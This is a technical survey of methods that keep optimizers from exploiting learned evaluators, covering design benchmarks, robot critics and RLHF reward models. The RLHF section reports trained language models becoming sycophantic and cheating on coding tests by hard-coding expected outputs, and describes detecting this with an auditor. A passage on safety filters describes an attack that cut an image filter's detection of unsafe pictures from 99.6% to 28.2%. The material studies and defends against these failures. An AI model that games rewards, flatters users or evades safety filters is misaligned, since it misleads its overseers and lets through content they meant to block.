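The experiment is strong evidence that a robust network's gradient tracks human judgment. The network received no data from the participants, yet its gradient pointed to a few effective directions in a space of about 150,000 dimensions. The match was imperfect, because people typically needed a change about twice as large as a similar network did.

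The same results show that fairly small changes to an image can change how people judge it. A photograph of a dog, altered so that most people call it a frog, is a success if the designer wants a picture that people recognize as a frog, but an error if the designer wants to know what was in front of the camera. In the second case, asking more people would not reveal the error, because they would share it, as members of an ensemble can.

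### Where robust classifiers and people part ways

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for pictures that one robust classifier confidently put in one class and another confidently put in a different class. They took four leading robust classifiers and searched the inputs of an image generator without using gradients. The search produced 1,008 pictures, and ten people chose between the two classes for each.

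Each classifier agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. The low figures partly reflect the design, because two classifiers always gave opposite answers to a two-way question, so the average across the four had to be 50%. One classifier could still have done better than the others, but none did. One that matched human judgment would have agreed with people about 86% of the time, as a simulation by Reznik and colleagues confirmed.

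The test of 17 other robust classifiers, which played no part in creating the pictures, doesn't have this constraint. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with people more often.

Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a classifier's behavior only within a small distance of natural pictures, while the pictures in their experiment could be anything the generator could produce. This fits the human experiments, which started mostly from photographs and stayed fairly close to them. A generator trained against a robust classifier has no such limit unless the designer adds one. Their experiment doesn't show how often such a generator would go wrong, because they deliberately searched for disagreements.

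### Quality, safety and truth

Object recognition suits adversarial training unusually well. People can label images correctly by looking at them, and changing each pixel by 8/255 almost never changes the correct label, for example from dog to frog. Other objectives may lack one or both of these advantages.

Small changes to a picture rarely affect its quality much, but quality labels are less reliable, and training on small changes would not remove a bias as broad as HPSv2's. Better agreement on similarity doesn't establish better judgment of quality either, because two pictures can be very similar and equally bad. Croce and colleagues leave assessing quality and guiding generators to future work.

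Truth is even harder to evaluate, because the picture may not contain the information needed to judge it. A generated photograph of a meeting that never took place can have natural faces, shadows and textures, and an evaluator that sees only the pixels cannot check whether the meeting happened. Small changes may also matter in other fields. Replacing one amino acid can stop a protein from binding, so an evaluator trained to ignore such replacements would miss real differences.

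Robustness has a clearer benefit for safety filters, because people can deliberately make small changes to a picture to evade them. Croce and colleagues attacked a CLIP-based detector that had helped to filter sexual images from LAION-5B, a large public dataset. With access only to the underlying CLIP model, they cut the share of unsafe pictures the detector caught from 99.6% to 28.2%. A simple detector that used robust CLIP to find the most similar labelled picture fell from 98.4% to 82.8%. Rejecting any picture that either detector flagged caught at least 91% of unsafe pictures under attack, but lowered the share of safe pictures that passed without an attack from 98.2% to 89.6%. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255. An unsafe picture unlike any of the labelled examples might pass the robust detector even without an attack.

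## Training evaluators on the outputs that exploit them

Adversarial training on small changes protects an evaluator only near its training examples, but an optimizer may end far from them, at an output whose true value nobody has measured. Some researchers therefore run a similar search while the evaluator is training and lower its scores for the outputs the search finds. This can correct broad errors that smoothing and a preference for flat regions do not fix. However, it is difficult to tell whether an output found this way is an exploit or a real improvement.

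### Climbing the evaluator, then lowering it

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, applied the idea to design from a fixed dataset. Their method, COMs, repeats two steps:

1. Starting from recorded designs, it takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current evaluator.
2. It updates the evaluator to fit the recorded measurements, while lowering the scores of the designs it has just reached and raising those of the recorded designs.

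If D is the set of recorded designs x with measurements y, and μ is the set of designs that the climbs reach, the loss is

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\big(\hat f(x)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

The loss raises the recorded designs because a network that lowers its output in one place tends to lower it nearby too.

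The earlier evaluator, 2 − x, has the wrong slope everywhere because the true objective is x. Suppose the recorded designs lie near x = 1. Climbing the evaluator's score from there leads to x = 0, so the loss lowers the score at 0 and raises it at 1. If the loss has enough weight, the slope reverses. But the loss uses no measurement at x = 0, so it would have lowered the score there just as much if the climb had found a real improvement.

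Trabucco and colleagues adjust the weight α during training so that a climb raises the score by at most a set amount τ on average. For continuous designs, τ is half the standard deviation of the recorded measurements. On the two tasks they checked, a larger τ made the search more stable. They don't explain why, and one would expect the opposite, because a larger τ makes the evaluator less conservative.

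They also prove that with a large enough α, the average score of the designs the climb reaches is no higher than their average true value. The proof treats the network as extremely wide and assumes that the true objective has a limited slope. This bound on the average score doesn't guarantee that the gradient points toward better designs. For example, if the true value is x, a model that outputs −x never overestimates it for x between 0 and 1, but its slope points the wrong way.

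### Results on design tasks

The benchmark had seven tasks, including designing superconductors, proteins, robot bodies and the 5,126 weights of a controller for the Hopper robot. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the benchmark supplied their true values. The table shows normalized averages over the seven tasks.

| Evaluator | Best of 128 designs | Median design |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.750 | 0.464 |
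| Ensemble, minimum | 0.829 | 0.529 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.852 | 0.528 |
| COMs | 0.985 | 0.590 |

COMs was the only method whose best design beat the best recorded design on every task. Its advantage came mainly from continuous designs. On a DNA-binding task, it scored 0.945, slightly below the single network's 0.977.

The median designs were less impressive. With COMs, the median Hopper controller scored 0.375, compared with 0.092 for the single network and 1.0 for the best recorded controller. For superconductors, the median was 0.386 with COMs and 0.476 with the single network, so the conservative evaluator may have limited the search.

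Trabucco and colleagues also plotted the designs' true value at each step of gradient ascent. With the single network, designs improved for a while and then got worse, whereas with COMs they improved and stayed good over the steps plotted.

A later comparison is less favorable to COMs. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) ranked 16 methods on eight tasks. COMs had the second-best average rank, 5.5, when each method could test only one design, but 8.5 when each could test 128. Plain gradient ascent did worse in both cases, with average ranks of 9.0 and 11.0.

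COMs failed badly on Branin, a standard test function of two variables. The best recorded value was −13, plain gradient ascent reached −245, and COMs reached −3,099. Branin never falls below about −308 inside the permitted square, so the COMs search had probably left the square. Yao and colleagues instead leave the evaluator unchanged and penalize designs that a second network can tell apart from the recorded ones. Gradient ascent with this penalty reached −2.9 on Branin, but its average rank with one design was 7.4, worse than that of COMs.

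### Lowering a critic at the policy's own actions

In robot control, the policy is already searching for actions that the critic overrates, so training the critic doesn't need a separate climb. Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, add this term to the critic's temporal-difference loss:

$$c\,\big(Q(s,a_\pi)-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\big)$$

Here a_π is the current policy's action in state s, a_data is the recorded action, and c is usually 0.3. The term has the same form as the first part of the COMs loss.

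For small differences between the two actions, the gap in value is approximately

$$\nabla_a Q(s,a_\pi)^{\mathsf T}\,(a_\pi-a_{\text{data}})$$

The penalty therefore mainly reduces the slope along the line from the recorded action to the policy's action. Suppose the critic's gradient is (3, 4) and the two actions differ only in their first component. The penalty reduces the 3 and leaves the 4, which changes the gradient's direction. A penalty on the gradient's length shrinks both components.

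The full method, SQAM, trains a policy that builds each action from random noise in ten steps, much as a diffusion model makes a picture. It gives each step a scaled copy of the critic's gradient at the finished action instead of backpropagating through the steps. The table compares success rates after training on fixed datasets for SQAM and TRQAM, an earlier method that does backpropagate.

| Tasks | TRQAM | SQAM |
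|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 41% | 62% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 36% | 54% |
| Moving two cubes | 81% | 58% |
| Moving three cubes | 50% | 72% |
| Moving four cubes | 19% | 54% |
| 4 × 4 puzzle | 99% | 85% |
| All 50 tasks | 68% | 75% |

These differences don't come from the penalty alone. With two cubes, Dong and colleagues turned the penalty off because a large c lowered performance. When they varied c on four tasks, success rose sharply on the two cube tasks but only slightly on the two walking tasks. The gains in the mazes may therefore come more from the rest of the method.

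Comparing penalties within SQAM isolates the effect better. With three and four cubes, the penalty on values worked best. Penalizing the length of the action gradient also helped, especially with four cubes. Training the critic only on recorded actions, or penalizing the distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones, barely helped. Neither method directly changes the critic's score at the policy's own action.

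Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned a large pretrained policy on a real two-armed robot. The policy succeeded in 26 of 90 trials after learning from demonstrations, and in 53 of 90 after SQAM. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because SQAM also used extra experience collected on the robot and the comparison included no version of SQAM without the penalty.

### Finding exploits in text

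With text, the search for a reward model's exploits mostly samples or edits whole answers. The method closest to COMs is PET, which Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. It fine-tunes a reward model r to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_{\text{best}})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_{\text{ref}})\big]+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

where y_best is the answer that r scores highest among 64 samples, y_ref is an answer from a reference model, and the last term is the loss on human preferences. PET lowers the score of every winning answer relative to the reference, good or bad, and only the preference data counteract this.

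*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) labels exploits explicitly. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a separate language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores poorly. It adds about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary answer as the preferred one and a suspected exploit as the rejected one, and then retrains the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the method could no longer find exploits.

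*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) corrupts existing texts by swapping characters and words, inserting unrelated sentences, and shifting the model's internal representations of words. For the swaps and insertions, the loss penalizes the reward model whenever a corrupted text scores higher than the original. Most of these corruptions are small, but an inserted sentence can be a large change.

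In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the reward model stays frozen. A language model called the Hacker learns to write high-scoring answers that pass as genuine. A small classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The policy then trains on the reward

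$$r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

In one test on high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, those values would reduce a score of 4 to about 3.2 for a genuine answer and 0.2 for an exploit. The formula works as a penalty only if scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small A would raise it.

### Effects on policy training

Xu and colleagues trained policies with PPO to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones, with each policy's KL divergence in brackets.

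| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| After PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

PET prevented the collapse without a KL penalty, even though the policy moved very far from its starting point. But the result was hardly better than that of the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. PET had a clearer advantage on movie reviews, where it scored 98.3 and the best earlier method scored 95.0. The goal there was positive sentiment, and the model that measured it had also labelled the training data.

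Their theorem shows that best-of-n selection with PET does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the preference data cover, provided the reward model can represent the true reward. A best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model it samples from, far below PPO's 114, so the theorem doesn't explain PPO's success at that distance.

Adv-RM mainly delayed the decline. With real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a test with a gold reward, the best performance during training rose only slightly. The full procedure used 672 GPU-hours, while ordinary training used 224.

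Tamber and colleagues hardened reward models using several kinds of corruption together, then trained 8-billion-parameter policies on them. A language-model judge compared these policies' answers with those of policies trained on the ordinary reward model. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the judge preferred the hardened model's policy in about 46% of comparisons and the ordinary model's policy in about 43%. With the stronger penalty, it preferred them in about 46% and 40%, respectively.

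Beigi and colleagues reported larger differences. Their sycophancy test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Their coding test measures how often it cheats on visible tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on tests | Hidden tests solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
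| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary reward, KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last two rows use exploits from the same source, so the Auditor adds something beyond the exploits. Its advantage more likely comes from reading activations than from being harder for a policy to get around. In the high-scoring test, genuine answers and exploits had almost the same average reward (0.91 and 0.89), but the Auditor could still separate most of them. Beigi and colleagues call retraining a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, but the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains, so a policy might get around it too.

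### Deciding what counts as an exploit

COMs, PET and SQAM lower the scores of outputs the search finds without checking whether those outputs are bad. This is safest when most of them are worthless, but it does harm when the search often finds real improvements, because their scores are lowered too. This may be why PET has a lower win rate with a KL penalty.

Adv-RM relies on a second reward model, which can fail in two ways. If both models overrate long answers, the search won't flag length as an exploit. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The second model may also be wrong when the target is right. For example, if the target correctly gives a short answer a high score but the second model underrates it for being short, Adv-RM would label the answer as rejected, and retraining would give the target the second model's bias.

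Disagreement between the two models is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. In the gold-reward test, its correlation with true quality was −0.05 on the starting model's answers but −0.70 on the trained adversary's answers, where disagreement was much larger. Four people also checked suspected exploits of three public reward models, with 50 examples for each method. They confirmed 100% of Adv-RM's examples for one model, 83% for a second and 79% for a third. One language-model judge confirmed only 24% for the second model, so the choice of judge can change most of the labels.

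Training on more exploits doesn't necessarily help either. Performance peaked at about 1,000 added pairs, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that larger numbers of similar examples caused overfitting.

Corrupting a text gives a more reliable label, since scrambling words or adding an unrelated sentence will rarely improve an answer. But the reward model learns only about the corruptions it is trained on, and Tamber and colleagues found that robustness often transferred poorly between types. In models that rank search results, training on inserted text cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, while training on character and word edits did not reduce it (23.0%). Even after combined training, a long search that replaced words with plausible alternatives fooled the reward model in 97% of cases, though it needed more edits. These corruptions also do not resemble the lists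 and extra length that policies learned to produce in the ensemble experiments.

Beigi and colleagues label a Hacker answer as an exploit if it scores well above the answer people preferred and its activations shift away from the rejected answer's in a different direction than the preferred answer's do. With this rule, the policy cheated on 18.4% of coding tasks, compared with 27.9% when they labeled every Hacker answer as an exploit. Labels checked against the tasks' own measures gave 19.8%, so the automatic rule did at least as well here. The rule can still miss an exploit whose activations shift in the preferred direction, or one that comes from a bias in the human preferences.

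The Auditor's accuracy is uncertain. Beigi and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit 82% of the time. They also report that it misclassifies only 4% to 9% of each group, but error rates that low would require an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two sets of figures must describe different test sets. The Auditor's coverage is also limited. When trained only on sycophancy, it cut answer length by about half but reduced cheating on coding tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%.

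### Moving less or moving better

A policy trained on a hardened reward may do better simply because it changes less during training. If training on the ordinary reward takes a policy past its best point, anything that slows the policy's change will improve the final result, even if the reward still points in the wrong direction.

The results from Tamber and colleagues do not rule out this explanation. Policies trained on their hardened reward models had lower KL divergence per token, and the strongest hardening gave the lowest. Tamber and colleagues interpret better answers with less drift as a sign of reduced reward hacking, but they did not compare policies at equal KL divergence.

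Results at two KL penalties provide a partial check. With the ordinary reward model, doubling the penalty lowered the policy's win rate against the original model from 55.5% to 52.5%. If the policy had moved too far, the larger penalty should have raised the win rate. Less movement is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although two settings are too few to show where the win rate peaks.

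With PET, the policy moved much farther from its starting point than the ordinary KL-penalized policy did, so staying close to the start can't explain its good result. That explanation also fits the auditing results poorly. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward reduced sycophancy by 14 percentage points but also reduced helpfulness by 9 points, while the Auditor reduced sycophancy by 31 percentage points and helpfulness by less than one point.

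## Limiting the slope and correcting the direction

A policy trained on a hardened reward may do better because it moves less or because it moves in a better direction. These two explanations correspond to the length, or slope, of the evaluator's input gradient, which determines how fast the score rises, and to its direction, which determines where a small step leads. Limiting the slope changes the direction only as a side effect, sometimes for the worse. Other methods train the direction itself, but they need information about the true gradient, which the data rarely contain.

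### Two kinds of error in one gradient

Suppose the true gradient at a robot's current action is (1, 0) and the critic's gradient is (1, 3). The critic has the first component right but adds a steep slope along the second that doesn't exist. Its gradient has length √10, or about 3.16, and its cosine similarity with the true gradient is

$$\frac{1\times 1+0\times 3}{1\times\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.32$$

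A step of length 0.1 along the critic's gradient raises the critic's score by 0.316 but the true value by only 0.032. Dividing the critic by 3.16 corrects the slope, so the same step raises the score by 0.1. The true value still rises by 0.032, because the division doesn't change the gradient's direction.

Many theoretical bounds use the length of the difference between the two gradients, which combines both errors. In this example that length is 3. Dividing the critic by 10 makes its gradient (0.1, 0.3) and cuts the length to 0.95, but the cosine stays at 0.32. A completely flat critic, with a length of 1, also scores better than the original, even though it gives the actor no direction.

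### Why rescaling changes only the speed

Multiplying an evaluator by a positive constant c changes each step of gradient ascent to

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,c\,\nabla\hat f(x_t)$$

This is ordinary gradient ascent with step size ηc. If the steps are small, the climb follows the same path but takes 1/c times as many steps, or ten times as many when c = 0.1. Squashing the scores into a fixed range with an increasing function h doesn't change the path either, because the gradient of h(f̂) is h′(f̂)∇f̂, which points the same way as ∇f̂ wherever h′ is positive.

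Some optimizers cancel even the change in speed. A step of the form η∇f̂/‖∇f̂‖ doesn't depend on the constant c, and steps in Adam barely depend on it as long as the gradients stay well above Adam's ε.

Rescaling does matter when the objective combines the score with another term. If a policy maximizes the reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy, dividing the reward by 10 is equivalent to multiplying β by 10. The policy then stays closer to its starting point, but the designer could get the same effect by raising β instead.

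### Refitting under a limit

Designers usually limit an evaluator's steepness by training it to fit the data under that limit, rather than by dividing a finished evaluator by a constant. Training under the limit reduces some slopes more than others. Gaussian smoothing, for example, removes narrow ripples and keeps broad slopes.

A gradient penalty can turn the gradient in the same way. In the earlier example, a slope with strong support in the data kept 91% of its size, and one with weak support kept 9%. If the first component of (1, 3) has strong support and the second has weak support, the gradient becomes about (0.91, 0.27). Its cosine with the true gradient rises from 0.32 to 0.96, whereas rescaling the whole gradient would leave the cosine at 0.32.

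If the data instead support the false slope strongly and the true one weakly, the same penalty gives (0.09, 2.73) and lowers the cosine to 0.03. This can happen when annotators consistently favour long answers, because every comparison then supports the wrong slope. A slope limit therefore improves the direction only when the errors are in the slopes that the data support least.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, apply a similar preference to design. Among evaluators that fit the data equally well, they prefer one whose predictions change little when random noise shifts its weights. They report that this improved many existing design methods. But they measure sensitivity by the change in the average prediction over the dataset, which is an imperfect guide to the gradient. This measure counts a weight change that shifts every score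 equally, although the gradient stays the same, and misses one that changes the gradient's direction but leaves the average unchanged.

### When a limit removes real differences

Slope limits restrict true slopes as well as false ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed the danger with classifiers of handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit excessive sensitivity by making a small change that alters the classifier's answer but not the correct one. They looked for the opposite failure, excessive invariance, in which the classifier's answer stays the same even though a small change has altered the correct one. For instance, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into what people read as a 5, but overly invariant classifiers still answered 3.

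One digit classifier came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test pictures, changing each pixel value by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not alter its correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues edited digits within this limit, using software that moved each picture toward a similar one of another digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the edited pictures. When people made the edits by hand, it agreed on 12%, about what guessing would achieve. The guarantee still held, but it only covered keeping the original answer, which was wrong once an edit had changed the digit people saw.

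The conflict arises whenever distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Shifting a digit slightly can change more pixels than adding the stroke that turns it into another digit. A classifier that tolerates changes as large as the shift may ignore the stroke, while one that tolerates only changes smaller than the stroke may misclassify the shifted digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task, because such a distance would make it possible to classify a picture perfectly by comparing it with labelled examples.

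The limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the 8/255 that researchers often use for photographs, where a change of 8/255 rarely alters the right answer. The experiment is therefore evidence against very large limits, but weaker evidence about moderate ones. An excessively invariant score barely responds to some changes that matter, so an optimizer has almost no slope to follow for those changes.

### Why a flat critic can make the best action unstable

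Flattening a critic can also make its preferred action change abruptly from one state to the next. Lee and colleagues derived this result to explain why robots trained with TD3 often make jerky movements. Let a* be the action at which the critic peaks in state s. The action gradient is zero there, and the peak has to move with the state to keep it at zero, so

$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial s}=-\big[\nabla^2_{aa}Q\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{sa}Q$$

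The first factor is the inverse of the peak's curvature, and the second is how fast the action gradient changes with the state. If the curvature is at least μ in every direction and the second factor never exceeds M, the best action changes at most M/μ times as fast as the state.

For a single joint with state s and action a, the critic Q = −μa²/2 + Msa peaks at a = Ms/μ. If M and μ are both 1, changing the state by 0.1 moves the best action by 0.1. If μ falls to 0.01, the same change moves it by 10. Rescaling the critic multiplies M and μ by the same number, so the ratio M/μ stays the same. A penalty that mainly flattens the peak raises this ratio, because it shrinks μ proportionally more than M.

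PAVE, their method, adds three terms to the critic's loss to lower M without lowering μ:

1. The first penalizes changes in the action gradient when noise shifts the state slightly.
2. The second penalizes changes in the gradient between one recorded state and the next.
3. The third penalizes curvature below a set minimum.

The table compares TD3 with and without PAVE over five runs. Oscillation measures how much rapid back-and-forth movement the actions contain. A reversal occurs when the critic's gradients at two successive steps point more than 90 degrees apart.

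| Task | Return | Oscillation | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 228 → 264 | 1.81 → 0.54 | 18.4% → 3.3% |
| Pendulum | −169 → −168 | 1.59 → 0.35 | 25.4% → 2.3% |
| Reacher | −3.6 → −4.0 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 1.6% → 1.0% |
| Ant | 4,299 → 4,649 | 2.04 → 1.77 | 35.5% → 33.3% |
| Hopper | 3,056 → 3,305 | 2.72 → 0.95 | 16.5% → 7.3% |
| Walker | 4,834 → 5,563 | 1.99 → 1.27 | 9.0% → 1.4% |

PAVE clearly made the movements smoother. Its gains in return are less certain, because on Ant and Hopper they are well within the variation between runs. On Ant, a method that penalizes jerky actions directly in the actor had a return of 5,538.

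Measurements of the critic partly support the theory. The formula assumes that the critic has a proper peak, curving downward in every action direction. On five of the six tasks, ordinary TD3 critics curved this way in only 14% to 47% of visited states, and PAVE raised the share to between 64% and 100%. A gradient penalty of λ = 1 worsened the lander's oscillation to 3.30, which fits the warning about flat peaks.

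The evidence on the curvature term is inconsistent. In one test on Walker, using the first two terms without it raised oscillation from 1.83 to 2.10, as the theory predicts. In another Walker test on different hardware, the same two terms lowered it from 1.99 to 1.50.

Fewer reversals do not show that the gradient is more accurate, since a critic whose gradient pointed the same wrong way in every state would have none. The only information PAVE adds about the true gradient is the assumption that it changes gradually. When a foot hits the ground, the best torque may change abruptly, and PAVE would then penalize a correct response.

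### Gradient targets from a learned model

MAGE, the method of D'Oro and Jaśkowski, follows from their bound on the policy-gradient error, which depends on the critic's action gradient and not on its value. The method trains a second network to predict the next state ŝ from the current state and action. Software can then differentiate the whole temporal-difference target with respect to the action:

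$$\nabla_a r(s,a)+\gamma\left(\frac{\partial \hat s}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\mathsf T}\nabla_{\hat s}\,Q\big(\hat s,\pi(\hat s)\big)$$

The first term is the action's immediate effect on the reward. The second is the action's effect on the next state, multiplied by how much that change is worth. The critic learns to match both this gradient and the usual target value.

For example, suppose pushing a cart one unit harder lowers the reward by 1 because of the energy used and adds 0.5 to the cart's speed, and each unit of speed adds 4 to the value of the next state. With γ = 0.99, the target slope is −1 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.98, so the cart should push harder. If the model wrongly predicts a gain in speed of 0.2, the target slope is −0.21 and the critic learns the wrong direction. The model trains on observed next states, not on direct measurements of how those states would change with the action,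 so it can predict states accurately and still have wrong slopes, which is the same problem the critic had. The formula also uses the critic's own slope at the next state, so errors there pass back to earlier steps.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski tested MAGE on a pendulum swing-up task, with a fixed random policy and the true equations of motion as the model. MAGE's critic learned an increasingly accurate action gradient, while an ordinary temporal-difference critic failed to predict it. They were surprised that ordinary critics nevertheless train reasonably good policies. Their error measure combines errors in slope and direction, so the ordinary critic's direction may have been better than its total error suggests.

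When trained only to match the gradient, the critic quickly became flat, with a gradient near zero everywhere, even with the true equations. D'Oro and Jaśkowski do not know the cause, but they prevent this by keeping the ordinary temporal-difference error in the loss. The (1, 3) example shows that a flat critic can score better than a steep, misdirected one on this kind of measure.

On simulated robots, MAGE learned at least as fast as every baseline over the first 100,000 steps. One baseline used the same kind of model to generate extra experience but did not match gradients, so the comparison isolates the benefit of gradient matching. In longer training on HalfCheetah, MAGE reached a return of 9,661 and this baseline reached 8,373, but the runs varied too much for the difference to be conclusive. On a pushing task, shrinking the model lowered the return only when the model was made much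 smaller. Learning the reward function from data reduced performance only slightly. Computing the extra gradients roughly doubled the training time.

In a random environment, the slope can also vary between outcomes. On a slippery floor, the slope for one torque might be 3 if the foot grips and −1 if it slips. If both are equally likely, the actor needs the average, 1, which neither outcome gives. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* reports that MAGE struggles in such conditions, and instead trains the critic to predict the joint distribution of returns and their gradients. The critic learns this from a network that generates varied next states and rewards, so if the network never generated a slip, the critic would still learn a slope of 3.

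The same paper proves that repeated updates converge when γκ < 1, where κ grows with how sharply the next state responds to the action and how sharply the policy responds to the state. If κ = 1.2, γ has to be below 0.83. Rewards then count for only about 6 steps ahead, compared with about 100 at γ = 0.99. When κ is large because of the robot's physics, the paper's only remedy is to lower γ.

### Estimating the gradient from the critic's values

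Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, avoid both the dynamics model and the critic's derivative. They compare the critic's values at the current action and at a randomly shifted one:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\frac{Q(s,a+\sigma w)-Q(s,a)}{\sigma}\;w\right]$$

The average of this estimate over many shifts w equals the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed critic, as in Na and Lee's method. Unlike Na and Lee's formula, this one subtracts Q(s, a) as a baseline, so adding 1,000 to every value does not change the estimate.

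Their theorem limits the error in the policy gradient to

$$\frac{L_\pi\sqrt m}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}+G\sigma\right)$$

where m is the number of action components, ε is the typical error of the critic's values at the shifted actions, and G limits how fast the true gradient changes. Small shifts amplify value errors, and large ones blur the true slope. If ε = 0.01 and G = 1, the best width is σ = 0.1, which makes the bracket 0.2. Cutting ε to 0.0001 reduces the best possible bracket only to 0.02.

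This method gets all its information from the critic's values. If the critic is right at the current action but its slope is off by −2 per unit, its typical error at the shifted actions is 2σ, so ε/σ is 2 however small the shifts are. The method can therefore filter out ripples, but it can't correct a broad error. Saglam and Kalogerias report that its returns on standard simulated robots match or exceed those of leading methods, which suggests that the filtering often helps.

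### Gradient matching between measured designs

Design datasets contain no gradients, but the difference between two measurements reveals the average slope along the line between them. Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, train an evaluator on such differences. For designs x and x′ with measurements y and y′, their loss is

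$$\left(y'-y-(x'-x)^{\mathsf T}\int_0^1\nabla\hat f\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)\,dt\right)^2$$

Each pair constrains the slope in only one direction. If two designs differ only in their first component, an evaluator with gradient (1, 3) fits them as well as one with the correct gradient (1, 0). Two designs must differ in the second component to reveal the false slope.

A more basic difficulty is that, with exact integrals, gradient matching differs from ordinary regression only in ignoring the evaluator's average error. The integral, multiplied by x′ − x, is exactly f̂(x′) − f̂(x), so the loss compares differences in value. Averaged over random pairs, this loss equals twice the variance of the evaluator's value errors. Ordinary regression minimizes the same variance plus the square of the average error. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via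 Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, defend gradient matching on the ground that adding a constant to an evaluator, which changes only the average error, doesn't move its best design.

Hoang and colleagues approximate the integral with slopes at six points on each line. They also choose pairs from sequences of designs with rising measurements, and add an ordinary regression loss. Any advantage over regression has to come from these choices, and the measurements are still the only source of information.

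Their theorem compares a search that follows the evaluator with one that follows the true gradient. After T steps of size η, the difference in true value is at most

$$T\eta L\,(1+\eta G)^{T-1}\,\max_x\big\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\hat f(x)\big\|$$

where L is the objective's Lipschitz constant and G again limits how fast its gradient changes. With 50 steps of 0.02 and L = G = 1, the limit is about 2.6 times the largest gradient error. The maximum covers all possible designs, including those far from the data, where the training loss measures nothing.

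On a four-variable test function, gradient matching had much smaller gradient errors than regression on inputs that Hoang and colleagues call out-of-distribution. However, they drew these inputs from a narrower version of the training distribution, so most lay near the center of the data. The test shows that gradient matching interpolates better, but it provides little evidence about designs beyond the data.

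The results on six design tasks are more practical evidence. The table shows the best of 128 designs, averaged over four runs.

| Task | Plain gradient ascent | COMs | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant body | 0.271 | 0.885 | 0.931 |
| D'Kitty body | 0.895 | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| Hopper controller | 0.780 | 2.270 | 1.572 |
| Superconductor | 0.699 | 0.565 | 0.732 |
| DNA, length 8 | 0.954 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
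| DNA, length 10 | 0.966 | 0.873 | 0.924 |

Gradient matching had the best average rank (2.8) of ten methods, although it came first on only one task. Removing the regression loss lowered the result on four of the six tasks.

Fadhel and colleagues found that the gradient error rose sharply as they reduced the training data from 8,000 points. Their method, OptBias, invents extra objectives by fitting many Gaussian processes with slightly different settings to the real data, then generates uphill and downhill paths on each one. The evaluator first learns the slopes that these functions have in common, then trains on the real measurements. With small datasets, OptBias found better designs than earlier methods.

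This works if the real objective resembles the invented ones. The Gaussian processes used here are smooth, but Kim and colleagues note that changing one amino acid can abruptly alter a protein's properties. All the invented functions may miss such a change, in which case they would agree on a wrong answer.

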